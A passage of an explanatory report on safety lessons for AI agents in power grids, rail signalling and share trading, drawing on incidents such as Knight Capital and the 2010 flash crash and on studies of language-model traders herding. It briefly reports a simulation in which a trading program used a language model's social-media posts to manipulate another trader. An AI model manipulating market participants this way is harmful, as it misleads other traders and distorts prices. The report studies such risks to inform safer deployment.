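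Speed alone would not have been enough either, because an AI agent with the operators' data would have lacked the same information. Operators had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying, according to pv magazine. Small rooftop panels, many of which disconnected as the voltage rose, were also largely invisible to the control room.

### What AI does in grid operation now

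Most of the AI in use on power grids forecasts, plans or advises. Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility, has partnered with Google on AI forecasting, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The New York Power Authority has used AI to analyse drone images for managing trees and other vegetation. Overgrown trees in Ohio contributed to the 2003 blackout. National Grid uses GridCARE to find room on its network for large new customers.

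Outage planning is a natural use for AI, because engineers have to work out which equipment they can safely take out of service at the same time. In July 2025, *MIT Technology Review* reported that California's grid operator planned to test Genie, a generative AI program from OATI, for reading and analysing outage reports that staff had been searching by hand. A missed report could lead to a bad plan, but an engineer would still have a chance to catch the mistake before anyone opened a switch.

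AI that advises the control room is one step closer to the equipment. GridOptions was already giving such advice in 2025, and more tools like it may follow. In July, Larson (2026) reported in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is funding AI to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. None of these projects is evidence that an AI agent can safely control high-voltage switches by itself.

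Direct control is easier to find at the edge of the grid. The British supplier Octopus Energy, for example, uses its Kraken software to decide when many customers' electric cars charge. A faulty instruction to all of these cars could move a large amount of demand at once, much as the German inverters could have removed a large amount of supply. Remote control of energy equipment also attracts attackers, who have struck the Ukrainian and Polish energy systems.

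Separate AI systems could also act together without sharing software, if they respond to the same signal. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes an imaginary smart grid in which AI trading agents herd in this way. The scenario does not show how likely this is, but existing plants already do something similar. Enlit gives the example of solar plants cutting output quickly when prices turn negative, which the Iberian panel identified as a source of stress on the grid. Faster and more widely used trading agents could make such swings sharper unless grid rules limit how quickly plants may change output.

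Regulators have only begun to find out where utilities use AI. On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission gave the state's electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and their policies for managing it. Utility Dive reports that the commission will compare those policies with accepted frameworks for AI governance. The commission's concerns include invented answers, misconfiguration, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", where a system works well until conditions change.

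Utilities will then have to report twice a year and say whether each system uses generative AI or older machine learning, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). That helps in judging how a system might fail. To find a failure that could affect several utilities, the commission would also need each system's supplier and version, and would have to compare them across utilities. Two utilities might each report a modest forecasting tool without knowing that both depend on the same model.

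The order requires disclosure but sets no limit on what AI may control. Connecticut may do something similar. In October 2026, its attorney general and consumer counsel asked the state regulator to review utilities' use of AI (Roman, 2026, *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*; Greenwich Free Press, *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe*). New York's first lists were due in mid-November, so for now the public knows more about individual projects than about how widely utilities use AI.

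### Why a grid has no simple safe state

Designers of automated equipment like to have a safe state that the system can enter on failure to stop harm from growing. A grid has no simple equivalent, because generation has to match demand from moment to moment. Disconnecting a line protects it but shifts its power onto other lines, and when a generator is disconnected, the remaining ones have to make up the loss.

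Shutting down the whole grid is stable, in a sense, but it is the outcome everyone is trying to avoid. The Iberian blackout disrupted trains, traffic signals and telecommunications, and left parts of Spain without power for up to 16 hours. A grid is also hard to restart. Attempts to restore supply from local power stations failed in at least six areas of Spain, which had to wait for power from neighbouring areas.

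Splitting off a small area can help if the area has enough generation of its own. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes a case where it did not. An overloaded line disconnected, then the area's two remaining connections did too, leaving it isolated with far less generation than demand. Automatic load shedding could not stop the frequency from falling, and the area collapsed at once.

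Deliberately cutting off some customers, known as load shedding, is often the closest thing to a safe action. It might have saved the rest of the region in 2003, but it harms the people who lose power and requires someone with the authority to do it. It also suits only some emergencies, as its failure in Spain shows. An AI agent could hardly use it as a default response to its own faults, because a false alarm would then cause a blackout.

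The remaining option is for a failing agent to stop acting, leave the equipment as it is, and hand over to people. Relays and the automatic controls on generators would keep working, so the grid could often run like this for some time. FirstEnergy's grid ran for nearly two hours after its alarms failed, and the operators could have prevented the blackout in that time if they had known about the problem.

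An assessor who lists "hold current settings" as the agent's safe state must also say how long it stays safe. That might be hours on a calm night with steady demand, but in Spain at 12:32 on 28 April 2025, leaving the reactors as they were was safe for less than a minute.

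## Rail signalling: fewer driver errors and network-wide stoppages

Unlike a power grid, a railway has a simple safe state. When equipment fails, the signalling can usually stop the trains, and a stopped train is in little danger as long as nothing runs into it. Engineers have designed signalling around this idea for more than a century. None of the failures described below involved AI.

### How signalling keeps trains apart

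A signalling system first has to detect where the trains are. Many lines use track circuits, explained in *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), a report by the US transport accident investigator, the NTSB. Equipment at one end of a stretch of track sends an electrical signal through the rails to a receiver at the other end. If the signal arrives, it holds up a relay and the stretch counts as empty. A train's wheels connect the two rails and divert the signal, so the relay drops and the stretch counts as occupied. A broken wire or a power cut also makes the relay drop, so the display shows a train that isn't there. This delays passengers but doesn't endanger them.

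When a signaller requests a route for a train, the interlocking checks it against the routes already set and the position of the points, the movable rails that guide a train from one track to another. It refuses any route that conflicts with another. Automatic train protection guards against driver error by braking a train that goes too fast or is about to run past the place where it must stop. On the Washington metro, the speed limit drops to zero whenever a train receives no speed command.

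Newer systems send these instructions by radio. Under the European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS), a computer in the control centre sends each train its speed limits and a movement authority, which is permission to travel along a specified part of the line. In communications-based train control, which many metros use, trains report their position and speed, and a computer calculates a safe gap that moves with each train. Trains can then run closer together than they could on a line divided into fixed sections. One computer controls every train in its area, so a single failure can affect them all at once.

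Each part can fail in a way that stops trains or in a way that wrongly lets them move. British engineers call these right-side and wrong-side failures.

| Part | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|
| Track circuit | Empty track counts as occupied | Occupied track counts as empty |
| Interlocking | Refuses a route that is clear | Allows two trains onto crossing paths |
| Automatic train protection | Brakes a train for no reason | Allows a train to go too fast |
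| Radio link | Message is lost and the train stops | Train receives a wrong or incomplete instruction |

Good design makes the failures in the middle column far more common than those on the right, and accepts the delays.

### What automatic protection has prevented

Even well-trained drivers occasionally miss a red signal. At Ladbroke Grove in London in 1999, a train passed a red signal and hit another train, killing 31 people. By the end of 2003, Britain had fitted thousands of signals with the Train Protection and Warning System, which brakes a train that passes a red signal or approaches one too fast. By the rail industry's own estimates, the risk from trains passing red signals fell by about 90% in the decade after 2001. Better driver training and clearer signals also contributed to the fall.

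The United States moved more slowly. In 2008, a commuter train whose driver had been texting passed a red signal near Los Angeles and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Congress responded that year by requiring positive train control, a more capable system, on many lines. Railroads finished installing it at the end of 2020. Federal investigators have counted more than 150 accidents since 1969 that the system could have prevented. These accidents killed more than 300 people, or about six a year.

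The American count leaves out any accidents the system might cause. Even so, the benefit is large, and it comes from a system that does one narrow job. The driver stays in the cab, and the system intervenes when the driver makes a mistake.

### When the safe response stops a network

Stopping trains is safe, but one fault can stop many of them. In 2016, trains on Singapore's Circle Line began to lose their signal and brake without warning, and this continued on and off for months. Engineers examined the affected trains and the trackside transmitters and found nothing wrong with either.

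London Reconnections' *From Rail to Road* recounts how three government data scientists found the cause of the Circle Line stoppages. They plotted each incident by time and place and noticed that the incidents moved along the line, as if something were travelling past the trains it stopped. Video of station departures pointed to train PV46. When the operator ran PV46 off-peak, other trains began to fail. *Rogue Train along the Circle Line MRT* (2016), published by GovTech, which employed the three, says PV46 affected trains behind it and trains going the other way.

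PV46 ran normally. A failure count for each train would have ranked it among the most reliable on the line, because the failures were recorded against nearby trains. Such counts could also mislead anyone investigating a fleet of AI agents that exchange data. In *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* (2017), Khaw attributed the failures to a hardware fault on the train and said that officials were checking whether the whole batch of components had the same fault. They were also considering shielded antennas and a backup antenna.

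Other stoppages have come from a single part or program. Hong Kong Free Press (2018) reported that four metro lines suffered delays of more than six hours on the same morning. In its first findings, the operator linked the delays to signalling software. Singapore's transport minister, Chee, told parliament that one faulty electronic card disrupted the North East Line in February 2025. Maintenance checks had given no sign that the card would fail.

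Stopping trains is the safe response, but it also gives outsiders an easy way to cause disruption. Polish trains carry a radio system that lets railway staff order an emergency stop. In August 2023, unauthorised people used it to halt trains in the north-west of the country, and Poland's security agency opened an investigation (Strzelecki, 2023, *Poland investigates hacking attack on state railway network*). Three days later it happened again in four provinces. TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms* reports that these stoppages delayed 25 passenger trains by an average of seven minutes, or about three hours in total.

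The railway operator said the false signals did not affect safety, because the radio system is separate from the equipment that controls traffic. But in a later case, the security agency ABW said a man had risked a large-scale disaster by stopping trains on bridges in Wrocław for more than a year. It announced his arrest in April 2025 (ABW, 2025). A false stop order does not send two trains onto the same track, but sudden braking can injure passengers, and a train stranded on a bridge is hard to evacuate.

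An emergency stop has to be quick and simple to send, which makes it harder to protect against misuse. Digital radio should solve most of the problem by encoding the signal. Poland's Ministry of Infrastructure (2025) reported that the new radio was in place on about 1,600 kilometres of line and that the current project covered some 13,800, but it could not give a completion date. A remote command that stops an AI agent at every site would be the same kind of single point of compromise.

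### Washington, 2009: a train that disappeared

The worst signalling failures let trains move when they should not. On 22 June 2009, a Washington metro train under automatic control ran into the back of a stationary one near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the driver of the moving train.

A track circuit had stopped detecting the train in front. An amplifier in the equipment room was producing a stray signal, which leaked through the metal rack into the receiver and looked like the signal from empty track. The stopped train was about 450 feet long and fitted entirely inside the faulty 738-foot stretch, so the signalling system could not detect it.

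The same fault caused a safe failure for the train in front and an unsafe one for the train behind. The system sent speed commands only to stretches of track that it registered as occupied, so the train in front lost its commands and stopped. The speed limit for the train behind dropped to zero but returned to 55 miles an hour 39 seconds later. Its driver pressed the emergency brake too late to avoid the crash.

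Technicians had replaced a component of the track circuit five days earlier and raised the transmitter's power from 30% to 55%. NTSB investigators found that the equipment detected trains correctly at 30% and at 60%, so an engineer who tested only those two settings would have concluded that every power level between them was safe.

The control room had no useful warning. Its software produced about 3,000 alarms a week for track that wrongly appeared empty and another 5,000 for track that wrongly appeared occupied, or one every 76 seconds in total. Managers had classed these alarms as minor, and the software deleted them after a minute if nobody responded. Because false trains appeared on the screens more than a thousand times a week, the software also removed any train that had gone undetected for 30 seconds, without raising an alarm.

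An AI agent might have helped here, because it could examine every alarm without getting tired, but a simpler rule might have been enough. The program that calculated speed commands used only the current state of each track circuit and kept no record of where trains had been. If it had treated each train as still on the line until equipment detected it somewhere else, it could have kept the second train stopped.

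The railway had also missed an earlier warning. In 2005, two trains nearly collided near another station, Rosslyn, after a similar loss of detection. Engineers wrote a better test for track circuits in response, but none of the technicians investigators interviewed after the 2009 crash knew about it. Old records showed that the Rosslyn circuit had been faulty since at least 1988, so it had run for at least 17 years with a dangerous defect and no collision. Even a long record without collisions was therefore weak evidence that a circuit was safe. The NTSB also sent recommendations to six other transit systems that used the same make of equipment.

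### Wales, 2017: a check that shared the fault

Signallers on the Cambrian lines in Wales control trains by radio from one centre, using a pilot installation of ERTMS. In October 2017 the system held seven temporary speed restrictions, each meant to give people at a level crossing enough time to see a train coming. The restrictions disappeared from the system, and the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's report (2019) explains how.

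Late on 19 October the computer that sends instructions to trains detected a conflict between two movement authorities and restarted itself, as its designers intended. It did this 10 to 12 times a year. The restart erased the temporary speed restrictions from its memory. A second computer was supposed to send them again but didn't, probably because of a corrupted database.

Before letting trains run again, signallers had to compare the restrictions on their screen with a printed list. The two matched because the screen was still showing data from before the restart. The program that supplied this data was the same one that had failed to send the restrictions. The next morning, three trains went over the affected line without their drivers reporting anything. The fourth passed through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h, and its driver noticed that something was wrong. Nobody was hurt.

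European rules require this kind of equipment to meet the highest of four safety levels, at which dangerous failures should occur less than once in a billion hours. The second computer met only the second-lowest level, and the designers counted on the signallers' check in the safety case to make up the difference. Since one fault could defeat both the computer and the check, the check added much less safety than they had assumed. A company that asks operators to approve an AI agent's plans would make the same mistake if the operators' screen showed only data from the agent.

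A high-speed line in France used related software but kept its temporary speed restrictions in memory that survives a restart. Its engineers had made the change so that track staff wouldn't have to check the restrictions after each restart, and had removed the hazard without knowing it was there. Singapore had a milder version of the Welsh problem in 2018. According to its Land Transport Authority (LTA), equipment that managed temporary speed restrictions on the Downtown Line fell out of sync with the equipment controlling the trains. The system detected the mismatch and blocked automatic running over the affected stretch.

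In a statement accompanying the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), Simon French, then Britain's chief inspector of rail accidents, wrote that digital systems rarely break down and that their dangerous failures tend to come from design. A design fault, like the flaw in FirstEnergy's alarm software, is present in every copy of the system.

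### Hong Kong, 2019: a backup with its own fault

At 2:44 a.m. on 18 March 2019, two trains collided on Hong Kong's Tsuen Wan Line while the metro company was testing new signalling with the line closed to passengers. Both drivers went to hospital and left the same day. The *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019), by EMSD, the government department that regulates railway safety, traces the collision to a computer that the company had added to make the service more reliable.

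The supplier's usual design has one computer controlling the trains in an area and a second that holds the same data and can take over immediately. For this line, the company asked for a third. If it had copied everything from the other two, a fault in the data could have disabled all three, so the designers left some data out. When the third computer took over, it had to rebuild the missing data from equipment along the track.

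The missing part included the places where trains' paths cross. Because of a programming error from July 2017, the third computer never rebuilt that part, so it had no record that two trains could collide at the crossover outside Central station. The test rehearsed losing the first two computers in the rush hour, with 34 trains running. One train hit the side of another at 19 km/h.

The designers were right to worry about a shared fault, but their solution replaced it with a different fault, in software that would run only in the rare case that two other computers had failed. The supplier had not fully simulated that situation before using real trains, and the design documents did not mention that the third computer lacked the data about crossing paths. Roderick Smith, one of the experts the regulator consulted, pointed out that simulations can cover only the situations that the people who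 write them have thought of.

An independent safety assessor had also raised doubts about the software in October 2018 and again in February and March 2019. The company postponed the start of passenger service by six months but continued the rehearsals, and the first eight went smoothly. When the regulator, EMSD, announced the findings, it said the company should avoid relying too heavily on its contractor. Still, the error injured so few people because the company was testing at night without passengers, and a company introducing an AI agent should test its backups under similar conditions.

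### Running trains by hand

When a fault stops trains, staff have to get them moving again, often without the equipment that normally protects the trains. In Wales, signallers and drivers relied on spoken and written instructions until mid-afternoon. After a signalling fault stopped several trains in Singapore in December 2024, drivers took over and ran them at 18 km/h (Malay Mail, 2025).

Low speed makes up for some of the lost protection. In Washington, a driver with permission to proceed without speed commands could go no faster than 14 miles an hour. Another mode, for use when equipment had failed, switched off all automatic protection and relied on the driver alone.

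Running trains by hand brings back the human errors that automation had removed, and staff have less practice and are under pressure to clear the backlog. In Shanghai in September 2011, metro staff were directing trains by telephone after a signalling failure when one train ran into the back of another, injuring more than 200 people. If an hour of running by hand were 100 times as dangerous as an hour of normal service, doing so for four hours during a signalling failure would add as much risk as about 17 days of normal service. An assessor who counts a safe stop as harmless leaves out this added risk.

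Unusual operations can be risky even when the signalling has not failed. During unrest in Hong Kong in October 2019, several stations closed and the Tsuen Wan Line ran only a short shuttle service. EMSD's *Highlights of RB's work* describes how a train with 315 passengers took a special route as instructed and hit the concrete buffer at the end of the track.

Keeping trains stopped has its own dangers, such as crowded platforms and passengers climbing out onto the track. Some people will drive instead, which is more dangerous than taking the train. The railway therefore needs a rehearsed way to run a few trains slowly before the fault is fully repaired.

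### Where railways use AI

In 2025 and 2026, railways have used AI mainly for maintenance, inspection and planning. They use cameras to find damaged track and models to predict which sets of points will need repair. Deutsche Bahn uses AI to help dispatchers reorder late trains on some suburban networks, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues include this kind of rescheduling in their framework. Cameras that detect obstacles ahead of driverless trains on open lines are closer to a safety role, but they have mostly been used in trials.

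No railway appears to have put a trained model inside an interlocking or an automatic protection system in passenger service. One reason is that engineers show that the software in these systems is safe by tracing each requirement through the design to the code, and they cannot trace requirements through a trained model in the same way.

This separation limits the damage that a bad dispatching decision can do. In Washington, controllers could change routes and schedules but could not override the speed commands that kept trains apart. International Railway Journal describes a fault on Hong Kong's East Rail Line in which a new software link overloaded the program that tracked trains. The fault could have sent a train the wrong way, but separate safety equipment would have prevented an accident. An AI agent dispatching trains would be under the same restraint, but it could still halt a whole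 network by sending trains to the wrong places.

The interlocking guards against the dispatching agent's mistakes only while the interlocking is working. If it fails and staff ask the agent which train may move next, the answer becomes safety-critical, because nothing will stop the train if the answer is wrong. A railway that wants to treat the agent as non-critical should therefore decide in advance not to use it when staff are running trains by hand.

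## Trading: lower costs and losses that build in minutes

A trading firm can stop more easily than a railway or a power grid, by cancelling its outstanding orders and sending no new ones. But it still owns whatever it bought before it stopped, which nearly ruined Knight Capital in 2012. And if many firms stop at once, people who need to sell can't find a buyer, which helped to crash US markets for a few minutes in 2010. Conventional programs, without any AI, made the trades in both cases.

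### How an order reaches an exchange

Someone who wants to buy shares gives the order to a broker, a firm with direct access to the exchanges. The broker's software includes a router, which decides where to send the order and may split it into many smaller ones. Each exchange keeps an order book, a list of the prices at which people are willing to buy and sell. The highest price a buyer will pay is the bid, the lowest price a seller will accept is the offer, and the gap between them is the spread. If the bid is $20.00 and the offer is $20.04, someone who buys 100 shares and sells them again at once loses $4. That money goes to the market makers, firms that stand ready to buy or sell at any time.

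Until 2003, people called specialists on the New York Stock Exchange published the best bid and offer by hand for the stocks they handled. The exchange then began publishing a new quote automatically whenever the order book changed, which got information to trading programs much faster.

*Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) used this change to measure how algorithmic trading affects costs. The exchange switched its stocks to automatic quotes in stages, so the researchers could compare stocks that had switched with those still waiting. Comparing stocks by how heavily algorithms trade them could mislead, because algorithmic traders may prefer stocks that are already cheap to trade. Spreads narrowed, particularly for large companies, and traders lost less to better-informed traders.

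If people trade a billion shares a day and pay half the spread on each share, narrowing the spread by one cent saves them $5 million a day. The study is good evidence that automation caused such savings on ordinary days, but it provides little evidence about rare failures, because they hardly affect the average spread.

### Knight Capital: one server out of eight

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 a fault in its router cost it more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, traced the fault back nine years in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

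1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg, but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005 it moved the counter that told Power Peg when a customer's order was complete. Nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked.
3. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg.
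4. From 27 July a technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Knight did not require anyone to check.
5. On 1 August orders with the flag arrived. Seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending orders to the exchanges after it had bought or sold all the shares the customers wanted.

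While processing 212 customer orders, the router made over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or almost 1,500 a second, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy back. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%. Some other investors got worse prices as a result and some got better ones, so part of Knight's loss was a gain for others, unlike the losses from a blackout.

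Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Staff could have read that many emails in an hour and a half, whereas the Washington metro's controllers had too many alarms to check. But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't look at them.

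Human intervention then made the problem worse. Engineers tried to find the fault while the router was still trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This left the old code running on all eight servers, although undoing the latest change is often a sensible first step. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

The SEC mentions three precautions that could have prevented the accident: having a second person check the installation, treating the emails as alerts, and retesting Power Peg in 2005. Each would have caught one particular mistake. Comparing the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it would have stopped the trading whatever the cause, because the router was sending out far more than customers had asked for. Another part of Knight's software had already recorded that the customers' orders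 were complete, but it didn't pass this on to the router.

A limit on the firm's total position would also have worked. The unwanted shares built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. At the morning's average pace, the account would have passed $2 million in under a second. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen that did not show the limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

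In a review the year before, Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not asked what would happen if the router malfunctioned. An inventory of failure modes starts from that question. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market, and had responded with fixes for that system only.

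A check on outgoing orders is especially useful for an AI agent because it doesn't require anyone to understand how the agent reached its decision. But given the failed check in Wales, the record of what customers ordered must not come from the agent itself.

### The flash crash: programs reacting to each other

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. This did not require a program to malfunction, as one had at Knight. Chilton (2010), a member of the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), concluded in the statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit".

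Traders were already nervous about economic news from Europe, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers. An investment firm then used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth more than $4 billion, whose value followed the S&P 500 share index. According to the joint report by SEC and CFTC staff, the program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

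High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and began quickly reselling them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the selling program sped up. The index fell about 3% in four minutes, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

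Many firms' systems stopped trading when prices began to look wrong. This was reasonable for each firm, but it left fewer buyers when they were most needed. With no better price available, the exchanges' computers filled some of the remaining orders at stub quotes, which are placeholder prices, such as one cent a share, that market makers post when they don't want to trade. The exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 of these trades.

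The selling firm had sold a similar number of contracts before, using a mix of manual trading and programs that took price into account, and that sale took more than five hours. The sale on 6 May took about 20 minutes. The decision to use such a simple program on an afternoon when traders were nervous was therefore partly to blame. Opinions differed on how much responsibility high-frequency traders bore. Paul Zubulake, an analyst quoted in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, thought the official report had cleared them. They didn't start the fall, but by trading with each other they sped up the selling program.

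Testing each program alone would probably have missed the danger, as it would have with the German inverters. A check like the one Knight needed would not have helped either, because the firm did intend to sell 75,000 contracts. Only someone who could see the whole market and pause it could have intervened.

### Do limits and circuit breakers work?

Pre-trade limits block an order before it reaches the exchange. In November 2010 the SEC adopted the market access rule, which makes brokers responsible for these limits. A broker must block orders that would take it or a customer over a set credit or capital limit, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size or because they are duplicates. It must also review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

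Most of the rule had applied to Knight for a year when the router failed. Knight limited how far an order's price could be from the market price, but not for orders that arrived before the market opened, including the 212 that set off the trading. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty and said the case was the first it had brought under the rule.

In May 2022, such limits stopped only part of a mistaken order at Citigroup. A trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. According to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a program that sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. A pop-up with hundreds of warnings, which relied on the trader to act, stopped none of the order. The trader was able to dismiss it without reading them all.

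Circuit breakers pause trading in one stock or the whole market after a large price move. In the months after the flash crash, US exchanges tested a rule that paused any S&P 500 stock for five minutes if its price moved at least 10% within five minutes. Price bands around each stock's recent average price later replaced that rule. Under market-wide thresholds introduced in 2013, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops all trading for 15 minutes at most times of day.

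Some of the best evidence for circuit breakers comes from the flash crash. At 2:45 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading in the falling contract for five seconds. When trading restarted, the price steadied and soon began to rise. Buyers might have returned anyway, but the timing fits the idea that programs had been reacting to each other until the pause interrupted them.

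It is less clear whether pauses help when prices fall because of bad news. The 7% pause took effect on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Trading restarted normally each time, but on three of those days the market closed lower than it was when trading paused. Nobody knows whether it would have fallen further without the pauses.

A badly designed circuit breaker can even cause selling. In January 2016 China introduced one that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Because the two thresholds were so close, investors rushed to sell after the first pause, before the second threshold closed the market. The breaker closed the market early on two of its first four days, and regulators then abandoned it.

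Circuit breakers therefore seem most useful against the kind of feedback that caused the flash crash. They are also less harmful than load shedding on a grid, since a 15-minute pause in share trading does little damage to most people. However, someone who urgently needs to sell has to wait and may get a lower price afterwards.

### What the Bank of England is worried about

Few trading firms seem to let AI agents trade by themselves. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) reports little evidence that firms use advanced AI in core trading, partly because they thought its unpredictability outweighed the likely gains. The committee expected the risks to grow as firms used more advanced AI. It also warned that a firm's incentives may not reflect harm to others, such as a market more prone to sudden moves. That would transfer risk from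 the firm to everyone else who trades.

In April Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected a parliamentary committee's accusation that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. Her reply, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), described plans to simulate when AI agents might herd, meaning trade the same way at the same time, and so deepen a market fall. The work could also explore whether to build public policy aims into the agents' goals.

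Breeden went further in a June speech, *Agents of change* (2026), raising the possibility of new market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI models and saying that relying on a person to approve every action was "unlikely to be realistic". Reuters reported this as a possible change of direction, because the Bank had long said existing rules were enough (Seers, *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*).

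The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, found that trading firms were using more autonomous AI mainly for research, help with coding, surveillance and other lower-risk tasks. It warned that if AI starts to outperform older models in tests, firms might rely on it directly for trading decisions, which would increase the risk that they all act alike. The Bank has started to study this plausible danger but has not shown that AI agents herd.

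### Do AI traders herd less than people?

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2026) reports one of the most direct comparisons between AI and human traders. Hansen and Lee, two economists in the US Federal Reserve system, repeated a 2009 experiment in which 32 finance professionals traded an imaginary asset, but used four language models instead of people. The asset turns out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time, sees what earlier traders did, and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing at the current price. Traders herd when they ignore their own hint and copy the majority.

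In the simpler version of the game, the price already reflects everything that earlier trades reveal, so following the hint is always best. The models did so in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. The models varied widely, from 98% for Llama 3 to 38% for Nova Pro and 37% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both below the professionals' rate. Those two didn't herd, but they often acted on one kind of hint and did nothing on the other.

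In the second version there may have been no news, in which case the asset is worth 50. The market maker is unsure whether traders know anything and adjusts the price too slowly, so copying other traders can be profitable.

| Decision in the second version | Professionals | AI, original instructions | AI, guided to maximise profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the hint | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Acted on one kind of hint only | 20% | 3% | 22% |
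| Copied the majority whatever the hint | 6% | 0% | 47% |
| Other trades that ignored the hint | 6% | 0% | 12% |
| Never traded, or traded against the hint | 17% | 0% | 0% |

The models herded less than people with the original instructions, but almost eight times as often when given extra guidance, which the professionals never received, on how to maximise profit. Hansen and Lee intended this guidance to stand in for the adjustments a financial firm would probably make before using such a model, so the last column may better reflect what firms would use.

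The low figure in the middle column came partly from a mistake. In one round, earlier traders had bought four times, sold once and passed once, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet calculated that the asset would be worth 30 if the hint was bad, and chose to sell in that case. Had it taken the earlier trades into account, it would have valued the asset at 83, so it should have bought. A firm would want to correct that error, but doing so produces herding. Herding can move prices towards their true value faster, but it can also push them too far.

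In another variation, the models followed the hint 99% of the time when green meant good news and red meant bad. With the colours swapped, they followed it 51% of the time, and in a quarter of decisions they bought on bad news and sold on good. They had learned this colour association from human habits. Copies of one model would share a weakness like this, so a confusing display could mislead them all at once.

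The experiment is good for studying how a model weighs its own information against other people's actions, but it can't show what happens when traders share the same information. Traders in the game can receive different hints, whereas a hundred copies of a model reading the same news story would in effect all receive the same hint. They would all sell together even if each followed its own information perfectly. Hansen and Lee's definition of herding excludes this case, and they leave the effects of shared models to other researchers.

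In another experiment, language models traded with one another in a setting where human traders tend to produce bubbles. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that the models usually kept prices close to the asset's true value, and that any bubbles were weaker than those people usually create. But the models finished with more similar amounts of money than people do, which suggests that their strategies were more alike. A market of such traders might have fewer bubbles but be more vulnerable to a mistake they all make.

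Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested what a shared mistake could do. They first gave seven models the same 64 trading situations and removed the part of each model's trading explained by the gap between price and true value. The remaining trading was more alike among the more capable models, and models from the same company were not significantly more alike than models from different companies. The sample is small, with only 21 overlapping pairs of models, but the result suggests that buying agents from several suppliers may not make them independent.

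They then built a simulated market with a single asset. When copies of a language model replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the true value more closely. In a second test, every agent received the same eight comments each round, all saying that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. With only AI agents trading, the price strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as it did with random traders.

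This shows that shared false information can turn helpful traders into harmful ones, and that the damage grows with their share of the market. It doesn't show that people would do better, because Ross and colleagues compared the models with random traders, which can't read the commentary. Human traders who saw nothing but unanimous false commentary might also have believed it.

Someone could also spread such commentary on purpose. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI traders, describes a simulation in which a trading program controlled a language model that posted on a social media feed. The program learned to use the posts to manipulate another trader that followed market sentiment, and raised its own profit by about 50%.

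The survey found no study that had measured herding among AI agents in live markets. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), nobody has yet tested whether AI agents herd more when markets are under stress, the conditions that matter most for tail risk. Agents that trade independently on a quiet day might not do so during an event like the flash crash of 6 May 2010.

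*Project Logos* (2026) may help to answer that question. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched the project in June with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. It will put language models in charge of investment portfolios in a simulated market to study what makes them act alike, including under stress. But it will compare the models with managers that follow fixed rules, so it won't settle whether the models herd more than the people they might replace.

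## Driverless taxis: fewer crashes and fleet-wide stoppages

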